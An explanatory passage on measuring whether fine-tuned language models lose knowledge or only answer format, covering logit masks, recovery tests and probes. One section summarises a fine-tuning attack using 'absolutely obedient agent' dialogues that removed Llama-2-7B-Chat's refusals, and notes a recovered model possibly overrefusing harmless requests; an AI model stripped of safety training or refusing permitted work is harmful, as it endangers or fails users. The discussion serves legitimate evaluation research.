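Published figures allow a test of that assumption. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) checked whether a model's most probable first token was a valid option letter. For Qwen-2-7B on MMLU, it was valid for 85.9% of questions and correct for 61.7%. Accuracy would therefore be at most 75.8% if every invalid first token were replaced with an option letter, and 71.8% if the model were as accurate on those questions as on the others. The model scored 68.9% when its choice was restricted to the option letters, which implies it was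 right on about 51% of the questions where its first token had been invalid, compared with 72% of the others.

In the same comparison, the estimate was too high for 13 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. Questions that get a badly formed answer seem to be harder on average, at least for these models, which were not fine-tuned further for the experiment.

The limit rules out very little when most answers are invalid. Llama-3.1-8B began its answer with an option letter on only 9.5% of the MMLU questions, so its limit was 96.9%.

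### Adding a mask and checking it

A logit mask gives a measured score instead of a range of possible scores. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. At each step, a program checks which tokens would keep the output valid and sets the probability of all the others to zero before the model generates the next token. A one-digit rating needs only one step, so generation stops after the first token.

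There is a simple way to check that the mask works. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $A$ the set of permitted tokens and $z_t$ the logit of token $t$. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. The mask removes tokens outside $A$ but leaves the logits inside $A$ unchanged. A token that had the highest logit in the whole vocabulary also has the highest in any smaller set that contains it:

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in V} z_t \ \text{ and }\ t^*\in A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \arg\max_{t\in A} z_t=t^*$$

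If the model's first token was already a 4, it must still be a 4 under the mask, so all of the improvement over the strict score must come from outputs that the strict parser rejected. If any single-digit answer changes, the code differs between the two runs.

This holds only if both runs use the same weights, the same prompt (including whitespace) and greedy decoding. With sampling, the two runs can draw different digits by chance. Small numerical differences, such as those from batching the items differently, can also change an answer when two digits have nearly equal probability.

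The tokenizer causes more trouble than any of these. In Llama 3.1, "D" with a space before it is a different token from "D" alone. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared both versions as answers to prompts ending in "Answer:" and found accuracy differences of up to 11%. With numbered options, Llama 3.1 8B scored the same both ways, because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit. But this means that without a mask, the model's first token after "Answer:" may be a space, with the digit second. A mask that permits only digits forces the model to skip the space, which may change the digit it picks. The prompt should end with the space, or the mask should permit a space first.

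The limit on repair can also reveal such differences in published results. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with a prefilled opening gave a valid first token on 99.3% of MMLU questions and the correct one on 64.0%. Considering only the option letters could raise accuracy to at most 64.7%, but the reported accuracy with this restriction is 68.4%. The two measurements must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which tokens counted as letters, so estimates from these figures are rough.

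Answers of several tokens are harder to constrain fairly. Suppose the permitted answers are "good" and "very bad", and the model gives these probabilities (invented):

- "very" first: 60%, followed by "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10%
- "good" first: 30%

The model gives "good" a probability of 30% and "very bad" a probability of 6%. But a greedy decoder under the mask starts with "very", and then "bad" is the only permitted continuation. Without the mask, the model would have written "very good", so the mask turns a positive answer into a negative one. According to the general formula in *AdapTrack* (2025), constrained decoding divides the probability of an answer by the total probability of the permitted tokens at every step, so it inflates the probability of answers that pass through steps where the model gave the permitted tokens little probability.

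*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls a decoding constraint minimally invasive if it still allows every valid output that the model could produce without it. In one test with Mistral 7B, accuracy was 41.5% without a constraint, 30.8% with a naive one and 41.8% with a minimally invasive one. The 11-point loss from the naive constraint is large enough to be mistaken for damage from fine-tuning. Using single-token labels avoids most of this problem.

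### How a mask can mislead

A mask always produces an answer, even when the model has no basis for one. In the example with 200 items, the 30 invalid answers could affect the score as follows.

| What the mask produces for the 30 items | Correct | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ratings | 0 | 40% |
| Random digits | 6 | 43% |
| Ratings as accurate as the valid ones | 14 | 47% |
| Always 5, when 60% of these customers gave 5 stars | 18 | 49% |
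| Only correct ratings | 30 | 55% |

A model that answers 5 by default scores higher here than one that has read the reviews and recovered its usual accuracy. With only 30 items, the number of correct answers can easily vary by 3 in either direction by chance, so the total isn't enough to tell the two apart.

One remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each true rating and average the five figures. A model that always answers 5 then gets 20%, the same as random guessing. Another is to delete the review from the prompt and see which digit the mask produces. If the digit is nearly always the same as with the review in place, the review isn't contributing much.

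Masking the first token also stops the model from reasoning before it answers. *Mind the Gap* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% on MMLU when it had to answer at once and 70.1% when it could reason first. If a model normally reasons first, masking may therefore lower its score and lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. It is better to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constraining the answer generally improves performance for the same prompt and reasoning. Constraining the reasoning helps only if the constraint permits suitable lines of reasoning.

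The original model needs the same mask, because it may also write some answers in the wrong form. Consider these invented scores:

| | Free decoding | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned model | 40% | 48% |
| Difference | 20 points | 18 points |

The mask raises the fine-tuned model's score by 8 points and the original model's by 6. The 20-point gap between them therefore narrows by only 2 points, so the 8-point gain overstates how much of the drop comes from form.

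### When the first token and the written answer disagree

If each option is a single token, scoring the options by likelihood and picking the most probable one gives the same answer as greedy decoding under a mask. For longer options, the script has to add up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, which favours short options unless it corrects for length.

Both methods assume that the model's first token reveals its answer. The large disagreements on MMLU in *My Answer is C* cast doubt on this assumption, and the disagreements were even larger on questions about public opinion. The first token and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, and in as few as 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

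In these experiments, an example in the prompt could strongly bias the first token. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer C, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, although the written answers were more evenly spread. A mask would have hidden this bias because it always returns a valid letter. Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer any of the MMLU questions about moral scenarios, so its written score on them was zero, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each. The written score is the right one for predicting what users will see, while the first-token score is better evidence of whether the model retains some knowledge despite refusing.

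*Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers are also more robust to small changes in the questions than first-token choices are, except for a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers mostly agreed. The paper strongly cautions against relying on first tokens alone.

Newer work by Cappelletti and colleagues helps explain the disagreement by distinguishing two faults. The most probable first token may not be an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may be an option letter that doesn't state the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". A mask doesn't reliably fix either fault, and it hides the second. Digits can mislead in the same way, since the 1 in an output that begins "1 of my friends" is not a 1-star rating. The researchers also counted how many different second tokens followed a valid first one, because a letter that is always followed by a full stop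 is probably an answer.

The first token of a model's written solution can have almost no effect on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with less probable tokens. On GSM8K, the base version of Gemma4-31B scored 70.0% when it began with its most probable token and 55.3% when it began with the twentieth most probable. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one first token but was about as accurate when it began with others, so its strong preference was a matter of style.

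It is therefore safest to record the written and masked answers to every item for both the original and fine-tuned models.

### Output habits that fine-tuning creates

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of answer can teach it to give that kind of answer on other tasks too. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, called this format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt included a worked example. After 500 steps, it gave one of those answers to more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

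The researchers also tested whether the model learned the format before the task. They shuffled the labels of the training examples, which preserves the form of the answers but removes any connection with the sentences. They then compared the weight updates from the real and shuffled examples. At the start of training, the updates pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, so the model was learning little besides the format. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. An early checkpoint may therefore already have a strong tendency to answer in the trained format even though it has barely begun to learn the task.

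This led to a method called ProMoT, which first trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of artificial input vectors, while the model's weights stay fixed. The soft prompt absorbs most of the format. The method then fine-tunes the model with the soft prompt in place, and users remove it for other tasks. Performance on those tasks fell much less than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the explanation that format caused much of the loss, although the original example, in which the model answered "True" to a trivia question, shows only that the form was wrong. A mask can't easily test that explanation here, because a trivia question has no short list of permitted answers.

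The type of fine-tuning affects where such habits appear. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) generated responses with fine-tuned models, then compared the fine-tuned and original models' next-token probabilities at each position in that text. LoRA fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities for the first 5% of tokens in each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed them throughout. Because a one-digit rating consists only of opening tokens, a LoRA-type change could ruin it but leave longer answers largely intact.

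Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, measured an output habit directly. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, to count objects. Then they asked it to describe 100 other images, a task that rarely calls for numbers. At each position in a description, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "7" or "three". Averaging over positions and images gives the number-token bias:

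$$\text{NTB}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\max_{v\in C}\,p(v\mid \text{image } i,\ \text{first } j-1 \text{ tokens})$$

Here $C$ is the set of number tokens and $n_i$ is the length of description $i$. Across several checkpoints from training different parts of the model, a higher bias was associated with a lower average score on eight unrelated benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. One affected model described an image as "There are 2 photos in the photo".

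The drop in the benchmark average depended heavily on which weights were trained. Training the whole model raised counting accuracy by 19.0 points but lowered the average by 9.0. Training only the attention projections, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, raised counting accuracy by 15.2 points and lowered the average by 0.2. The number-token bias stayed near its original level after this training.

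The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer training would increase both the bias and any hidden damage even if neither caused the other. Zhu and colleagues also found that a penalty for changing the output probabilities kept the benchmark scores up, but such a penalty probably limits internal changes as well. The most convincing result is that the fully trained model's average, which had fallen from 76% to 63% after training on counting, rose to 74% after training on medical questions. Medical questions are unlikely to have retaught skills such as reading charts, so much of that ability had probably survived.

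The same kind of probe would work for product ratings. If a model writes reviews when it should give a digit, an experimenter can add up the probabilities of the five digits at the answer position, before and after fine-tuning. If the total falls sharply but the digits' ranking by probability stays the same, that would be the clearest sign of a learned habit.

### Testing other instructions

A model that no longer answers with a single digit may have lost one format or its general ability to follow instructions. Benchmarks of instructions that a script can check help distinguish these cases. Typical instructions are to write only in lowercase, use exactly three paragraphs or include a certain word. The scoring doesn't depend on the quality of the text, so the same standard applies to the original and the fine-tuned model.

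The results are easiest to interpret separately for each kind of instruction. If a model trained on short answers fails only when asked for 300 words, it has probably just learned to write short answers. If it also fails requests about capital letters and required words, the collapse is broader. A pass doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, because an empty output satisfies "use fewer than 50 words". A model can also fail a format request because it can't handle the subject, so it helps to include subjects that the original model handles easily.

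### When the wrong form looks like a safety problem

Badly formed answers can also distort safety measurements, where another model usually does the scoring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data and then gave them 1,840 harmful or unsafe requests. One training set was ARC, a collection of school science questions answered with a single letter. Some of the models trained on it answered the safety requests with single letters too.

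Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these single-letter replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help. After training on ARC, the reported rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-3-8B. On their own, these figures could be misread as showing that training on science questions had made the models dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the unsafe labels reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety, probably because such replies were unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

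Answers in the wrong form can also make a model look safer than it is. After training on a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen-3-4B's reported rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 5.2%. Models trained on that set also tended to give one-word replies to the safety requests, so part of the apparent improvement may have occurred because the model couldn't write a harmful answer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the responses, which they computed with GPT-2, alongside the safety score. High perplexity is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove they are incoherent, because a good one-letter answer can also be improbable. They also suggest rewriting the safety requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, for instance as multiple-choice questions. A harmful preference can then show up in the only form of answer the model still gives.

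*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes a similar problem in models whose activations researchers alter directly. It filters out incoherent text and uses a second judge to check whether the response carries out the harmful request, a check that a single-letter response would fail.

Even a well-formed answer may not reflect a stable view. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and counted contradictions, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain them. Leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had narrowly fine-tuned to study an unwanted behaviour often did, including on questions about AI safety. A single sampled answer from one of those fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning taught it, even if a parser can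 read the answer.

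## Can the lost performance be brought back, and what does recovery prove?

A recovery test works even for tasks that a logit mask can't handle, such as trivia questions and translations. The experimenter tries to restore the lost performance with a small intervention, such as a new prompt or some brief training. If performance returns and the intervention couldn't have supplied the knowledge the task requires, the model must have had that knowledge all along.

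Suppose a fine-tuned model no longer says where people were born, but prefilling its answer with "Born in:" brings back the correct birthplaces of 1,000 people. The prefill contains no birthplaces, so the answers must have come from the weights. If the experimenter had trained the model on a list of the 1,000 birthplaces, the same score would not show that the knowledge had survived fine-tuning, because the model could have learned the answers from the list.

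### How much an intervention could teach

It makes sense to start with the interventions that could teach the model least, because success with them is the easiest to interpret.

| Intervention | What it could teach |
|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Very little, unless the new wording contains hints or worked examples |
| Prefilling the opening | The form of the answer, and sometimes the answer itself |
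| Training on unrelated data | Habits of form and style, and perhaps general skills |
| Training on a few old examples | The task, and every fact in the examples |

Prefilling can supply the correct answer when responses are scored on their opening words. If a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests, prefilling "I cannot help with that" produces a refusal whether or not any of its safety training survives.

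There is a theoretical reason to expect rewording to work. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues credit Kotha and colleagues (2023) with the view that instruction tuning suppresses a model's performance on inputs unlike the tuning data. On this view, the model still has the ability but applies its newly trained behaviour instead. Conjugate prompting tests this by making a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, for example by translating it into another language. If the original model rates English reviews more accurately than Spanish ones, and fine-tuning on English text reverses this, then fine-tuning has probably hidden the ability to rate English reviews rather than removed it. A poor score in Spanish is harder to interpret, because the model may read Spanish less well.

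### Recovery without the old training data

Training on one task sometimes accidentally restores performance on another. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, one after another. The table shows the scores on three of the tasks after each stage.

| Latest training task | Chinese opinion posts | Tone of financial statements | Science questions |
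|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese opinion posts | 56.6% | – | – |
| Tone of financial statements | 37.9% | 71.3% | – |
| Meeting summaries | 36.5% | 29.8% | – |
| Python code | 44.1% | 37.1% | – |
| Science questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Arithmetic, first set | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| Arithmetic, second set | 43.3% | 66.6% | 22.4% |
| Simplifying Swiss news | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% |

After training on the science questions, the model classified none of the financial statements correctly. Training on arithmetic then brought the score back to 62.4%. Arithmetic exercises can hardly teach a model to judge the tone of a financial speech, so the ability must have survived. The score of exactly zero also suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form, since guessing among a few labels would have produced some correct answers.

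Zhang and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models had lost knowledge by training them on unrelated text. They instruction-tuned Llama 2 models for ten epochs (passes through the data), then trained the model from each epoch on about 40,000 ordinary web passages, with as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. They chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well, so that the text would teach it little. This training brought perplexity on other web text back to the original model's level, no matter how long the instruction tuning had lasted.

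Accuracy did not always recover fully. On MMLU and ARC, models from the early epochs returned to the original level or slightly above it, while models from the late epochs improved but stayed below it. Zhang and colleagues call the early loss pseudo forgetting and the late loss actual forgetting. The differences are small. All the MMLU scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are between roughly 41% and 47%. Training the original model on the same web passages would show whether the passages raise the scores, which matters most for the models that ended up above the original.

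The largest recovery used ten examples. Zheng and colleagues repeated an attack that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten dialogues presenting it as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten training steps, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then trained the damaged model for ten epochs on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals written by the original model, and the share fell to 0.77%.

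Zheng and colleagues consider it implausible that ten examples could erase safety training that typically uses more than 100,000, and the recovery supports their view. However, refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples may be enough to teach it from scratch. The test consisted only of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. One of the ten training examples was a refusal to explain how to legally evict a tenant, which suggests the model may have learned to refuse too much. Testing it on harmless requests, and giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training, would help show whether the examples restored the original safety training or taught refusal from scratch.

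### Facts about invented people

Zheng and colleagues designed their main experiment so that the recovery data could not contain the answers. They invented people and gave each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and the employer's city. They drew these facts independently at random, except for the employer's city, which depends on the employer. So guessing is right at most 1% of the time for five of the six facts, and knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's.

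The experiment had four steps:

1. A model with random initial weights learned the biographies of 100,000 people from ordinary sentences.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from this group, such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?"
3. It learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. It had never seen their biographies, so it had to learn the facts from the questions and answers.
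4. To test recovery, the researchers took checkpoints from the whole process, trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

During the third step, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Recovery training brought accuracy back to nearly 100% for checkpoints from this period, and to 96% for the model at the end of the step. The recovery data did not contain the facts in the test half, so the model must have retained almost all of them.

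Neither the scoring method nor the amount of training explains this result. The graph of the drop shows the average probability of the correct first token, while the recovered scores require every token of the answer to be right. But a separate comparison, apparently scored by complete answers, gives 11.2% before recovery, so the difference in scoring can't explain the gap. If the recovery used the fine-tuning batch size, one epoch took around 3,000 steps, about twenty times as many as the drop. That would be a serious problem if the recovery data had included the tested facts, but it covered other people, and training on their birthdays can't reveal the birthdays being tested, however long it runs.

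The timing of the drop also varied with the learning rate, which is evidence against a brief instability at the start of training. With plain gradient descent, the drop came after about 3,000 steps at one learning rate and about 6,000 at half that rate. This matches the inverse relation that Luo and colleagues found for changes in output. There was little forgetting with only 20 or 200 new people per task.

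The old and new questions had the same format, so the model was probably still giving answers of the right kind, such as a city when asked for a city. Neither a parser nor a mask would then have revealed a problem. The model still contained the facts but could not retrieve them, which partly resembles both instruction-following collapse and representation damage.

### Is "alignment plus knowledge" a measurement?

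Zheng and colleagues summarise their explanation in an equation:

$$\text{Task performance} = \text{Task alignment} + \text{Underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment here means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. Taken literally, the sum is wrong. A model that has learned to answer questions about birthdays but has never seen a particular person's birthday scores about zero on that person, although the sum would still give it credit for alignment. Conversely, the model in the experiment had nearly all the old facts and scored 11%. Both ingredients are necessary, so a product fits better:

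$$P = K \times A$$

If the recovered accuracy of 96% measures the knowledge $K$ and the accuracy before recovery was $P = 11\%$, the alignment $A$ is about 0.12. But $A$ is calculated by dividing $P$ by $K$, so the equation holds whatever the scores are. It would become a testable claim if somebody measured alignment separately and used it to predict $P$.

The loss can be divided more simply into the part that the recovery test restored and the part that it didn't. If the model started at 100%, it lost 89 points, and the test restored 85 of them. This split depends on the recovery method, since a better one might have restored the other 4 points too.

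The paper's formal definition counts knowledge as retained only if training on data with no overlapping knowledge returns the loss on the old task to exactly its original value, so a recovery to 96% fails. A usable definition needs a tolerance and should name the recovery method.

### Keeping the facts within reach

If the facts remain stored, a better training method should be able to keep them usable. Zheng and colleagues froze the model's lowest layers, including the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens). Their analysis of the weights suggested that changes in these layers caused much of the loss. The table compares this method with others.

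| Training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Seven lowest layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled the score without any old data, but more than half of the stored facts were still inaccessible. Mixing in old questions worked much better.

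On more realistic tasks, the number of frozen layers mattered a lot. In a test that taught a model new facts in ten batches, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the average success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%.

Freezing six layers also blocked the ten-dialogue attack, after which only 1.15% of harmful requests succeeded. This is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than it seems, because freezing may have stopped the model from learning much from the dialogues. In the responses that Zheng and colleagues print, the model shows no sign of the "obedient agent" identity.

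### Can software detect spurious forgetting during training?

Recovery tests take time and are run only after the damage has occurred. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a detector that runs during training. For each position in an answer, it scores how well the model's output matches the correct token. The alignment depth is the number of consecutive tokens, counted from the start, that score at least 0.7. Wang argues that ordinary fine-tuning aligns only the first three to five tokens, so a small disturbance there can spoil an otherwise intact answer.

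The detector combines this score with the similarity of the model's internal activations before and after training, the size of the gradients and the drop in performance. Wang reports that it distinguishes spurious from true forgetting with 86.2% to 90.6% accuracy in Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

These figures don't show that the detector can detect surviving knowledge. Wang produced the "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers, and the "true" cases by training for ten epochs with little old data. The labels come from the training method, not from an independent test of what the model retained. Since frozen layers keep activations similar, the detector may only be distinguishing between the two training methods.

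The repair experiments leave the same doubt, because they train the output layer on 50 to 100 labelled examples of the old task. One of the two data sets divides 150 kinds of customer request among 15 tasks, so the model gets roughly five to ten examples of each kind, which may be enough to relearn the categories. Wang also cites Zheng and colleagues as showing that the harmful updates mainly affect the output layer, but Zheng and colleagues emphasised the lowest layers.

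Some of the reported details are hard to reconcile. In one mixed test, the detector identified 89.2% of spurious and 87.2% of true cases, which implies error rates of 10.8% and 12.8%, but the same table gives a false negative rate of 4.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. Repair took 12.5 seconds for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 9.2 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter model, although larger models normally take longer per step. The paper also says all experiments used models deployed through Ollama, a program normally used to run models rather than train them.

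The formula for the final score creates a further problem. With the typical weights, it is

$$S = 0.4(1-A) + 0.4R + 0.2\,\Delta P$$

where $A$ is the alignment score, $R$ the estimated chance of recovery and $\Delta P$ the performance drop. The program considers either kind of forgetting only if $S$ exceeds 0.6. For the smallest model's true forgetting on the customer requests, Wang reports average values of $R = 0.42$ and $\Delta P = 0.45$. With these values, $S$ exceeds 0.6 only if $A$ is below about 0.15. Otherwise, the program would report no forgetting at all, despite a 45-point drop. The idea of measuring alignment token by token deserves a proper test, but the evidence for this detector is weak.

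### Restoring instruction following by distillation

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a more practical recovery. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents, and in one version it mixed in 30% chat data with answers generated by the original Qwen3-8B. It then used the original model as a teacher to try to restore the lost instruction following.

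In on-policy distillation, the damaged model (the student) writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. Here, the reward for token $x_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is a model's probability for the token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reward is negative when the student uses a token that the teacher considers less likely. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which fixed example answers can't provide.

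The prompts came from a general chat collection unrelated to the company's documents. The table gives scores for questions about the documents and for IF-eval, a test of instruction following.

| Stage | Document questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

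Distillation recovered 4 of the 6 points that the mixed version had lost. Mixing in chat data had already prevented most of the damage, and the repair did not start from the model that had fallen to 45%, so these figures don't show whether distillation could have restored that model's performance.

The rise from 36% to 41% on the document questions is better evidence of hidden knowledge. The teacher had never seen the documents and scored only 18%, so it couldn't have taught the student their contents. Unless the rise is due to chance, the student probably became better at using facts it had already stored. We can't conclude the same from the instruction-following result, because the teacher was good at following instructions and could have taught the student that skill.

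### Recovery or fresh learning?

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. It had never been through that reinforcement learning itself, so this was not a recovery in the usual sense.

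Training on only a few prompts can still involve a lot of teaching. In a variant with a single mathematics problem, the student wrote 5,120 solutions over 20 steps and received a grade for every token. Its score on a separate mathematics test came close to the teacher's. The base model may already have had much of this ability in a hidden form, but even then, fast improvement doesn't show which stage of training supplied it.

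The most useful control gives the same recovery training to a model that never had the skill. Ideally, this model is the same size, starts from a similar score and differs only in its earlier training. For a skill learned in instruction tuning, the base model is a natural candidate. Comparing the two at several amounts of training produces relearning curves. These are invented accuracies for a task on which the original model scored 80%:

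| Old examples used for recovery | Fine-tuned model | Model that never had the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 72% | 38% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |
| 500 | 80% | 79% |

An experimenter who tested only with 500 examples would see a complete recovery and might attribute it to stored knowledge, although the other model learned nearly as much from scratch. With 10 examples, the fine-tuned model is 34 points ahead, which is good evidence that it had kept something. That may be something general, such as a better grasp of customer language, rather than the skill itself. Both models also need suitable learning rates, or one may learn more slowly just because its rate is worse.

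Testing on facts absent from the recovery data is a stricter control, and the experiment with invented people shows how well it can work. It suits unrelated facts, but it can't show whether a skill such as arithmetic or predicting ratings survived fine-tuning or was relearned from the recovery data, because good examples of a skill are supposed to help with new cases.

For rating tasks, shuffling the answers in the recovery examples may help show whether the model kept its ability to judge reviews. The shuffled examples still show that the answer should be a digit, but not which digit each review deserves. If accuracy returns after a few training steps, the model could probably still judge reviews before recovery began. If accuracy doesn't return, the result is unclear, because the shuffled examples may have taught the model to ignore the review.

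### When nothing brings it back

A failed recovery test shows only that the chosen method didn't work. In the TRACE experiment, the score for judging financial statements fell from 71.3% to 29.8% after training on meeting summaries. Training on Python code raised it only to 37.1%, and training on science questions lowered it to zero. Arithmetic exercises then raised it to 62.4%, so the earlier low scores did not show that the ability was gone. The science score stayed near 24% through all three remaining tasks, but this evidence doesn't show whether the knowledge had disappeared or needed a different kind of training to bring it back.

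Recovery training can also do damage. Thinking Machines fine-tuned the undamaged Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, and its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. A recovery attempt with ordinary fine-tuning may therefore destroy some of the ability it is meant to reveal. Running the same training on the original model shows how large this side effect is.

In the late epochs of the study by Zhang and colleagues, web-text training returned perplexity to normal, but accuracy stayed low. This makes real loss more plausible than it would be if the training had changed nothing. Still, normal perplexity on web pages doesn't show that the model can retrieve every fact it has stored, and training on a few of the old question-and-answer pairs might have helped where web text did not.

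A report of a failed recovery test should state which methods were tried and how much training was used, for example "three rewordings and 200 steps on unrelated chat data did not restore the score". Claiming that the knowledge was erased would need separate evidence from inside the model.

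## Are the model's internal representations damaged?

To show that fine-tuning erased something, an experimenter has to examine the activations. Suppose that in the original model one number in the activations is high for approving reviews and low for disapproving ones, and that later layers turn this number into a star rating. After fine-tuning, the ratings are wrong. There are three possibilities:

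- The information is gone. The number is now about the same for every review, and no other number has taken over its role.
- The information has moved. A different number now separates approval from disapproval, but the later layers still respond to the first one.
- The information is present but unused. The number is as informative as before, but the later layers output a 5 whatever its value.

The first two count as representation damage. In the third, the fault lies further on, and these activations may not have changed at all.

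### Fitting a probe before and after

A linear probe can tell these cases apart. For star ratings, it takes the activations $h$ from one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, and computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $p$ contains a probability for each of the five ratings. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, while the language model stays fixed.

The test needs two probes. The experimenter fits the first to the original model's activations and applies it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The experimenter fits the second from scratch to the fine-tuned model's activations, then scores both probes on reviews that were not used to fit either one.

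| Old probe | Refitted probe | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Wrong | The information is in place but unused |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Wrong | The information has moved |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Wrong | The information is gone from this layer, or no longer in a linear form |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Right | The information has moved, and the later layers have adapted |
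| Accurate | Inaccurate | Right or wrong | There were too few examples to refit the probe |

The last row is a useful check because refitting could always produce the old values of $W$ and $b$. With enough data, the refitted probe should therefore do at least as well as the old one.

"Accurate" here means about as accurate as a probe of the original model. Accuracy on the training reviews is uninformative, because a probe with 4,096 inputs per review can fit 500 reviews perfectly even if their ratings are random. A probe with a lot of training data may also learn to work out the ratings itself from traces of individual words. Training the same kind of classifier on simple word counts shows how much of the probe's accuracy could come from individual words.

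### Where the method comes from

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) developed this use of probes for image classifiers in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They give a simple example of why a network's accuracy can mislead. Shuffling the order of the activations that feed the output layer makes the network's answers useless, but a probe fitted to the shuffled activations would be as accurate as before because every number is still there.

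They define representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy between the best linear classifier for the old activations and the best one for the new activations:

$$\text{Acc}(W_a, \theta_a) - \text{Acc}(W_b, \theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_a$ are the weights before the new training, $\theta_b$ the weights after it, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ the classifiers fitted to each.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify half of the categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to 63%, but the accuracy of a probe refitted on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Most of the lost performance therefore came from a mismatch between the activations and the old output layer, which in effect served as the old probe.

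However, the 5.7 points lost after the second task are about a quarter of what the later blocks had added. In the original network, a probe on the first block of layers already scored 63.5%, and the later blocks raised that by about 22 points.

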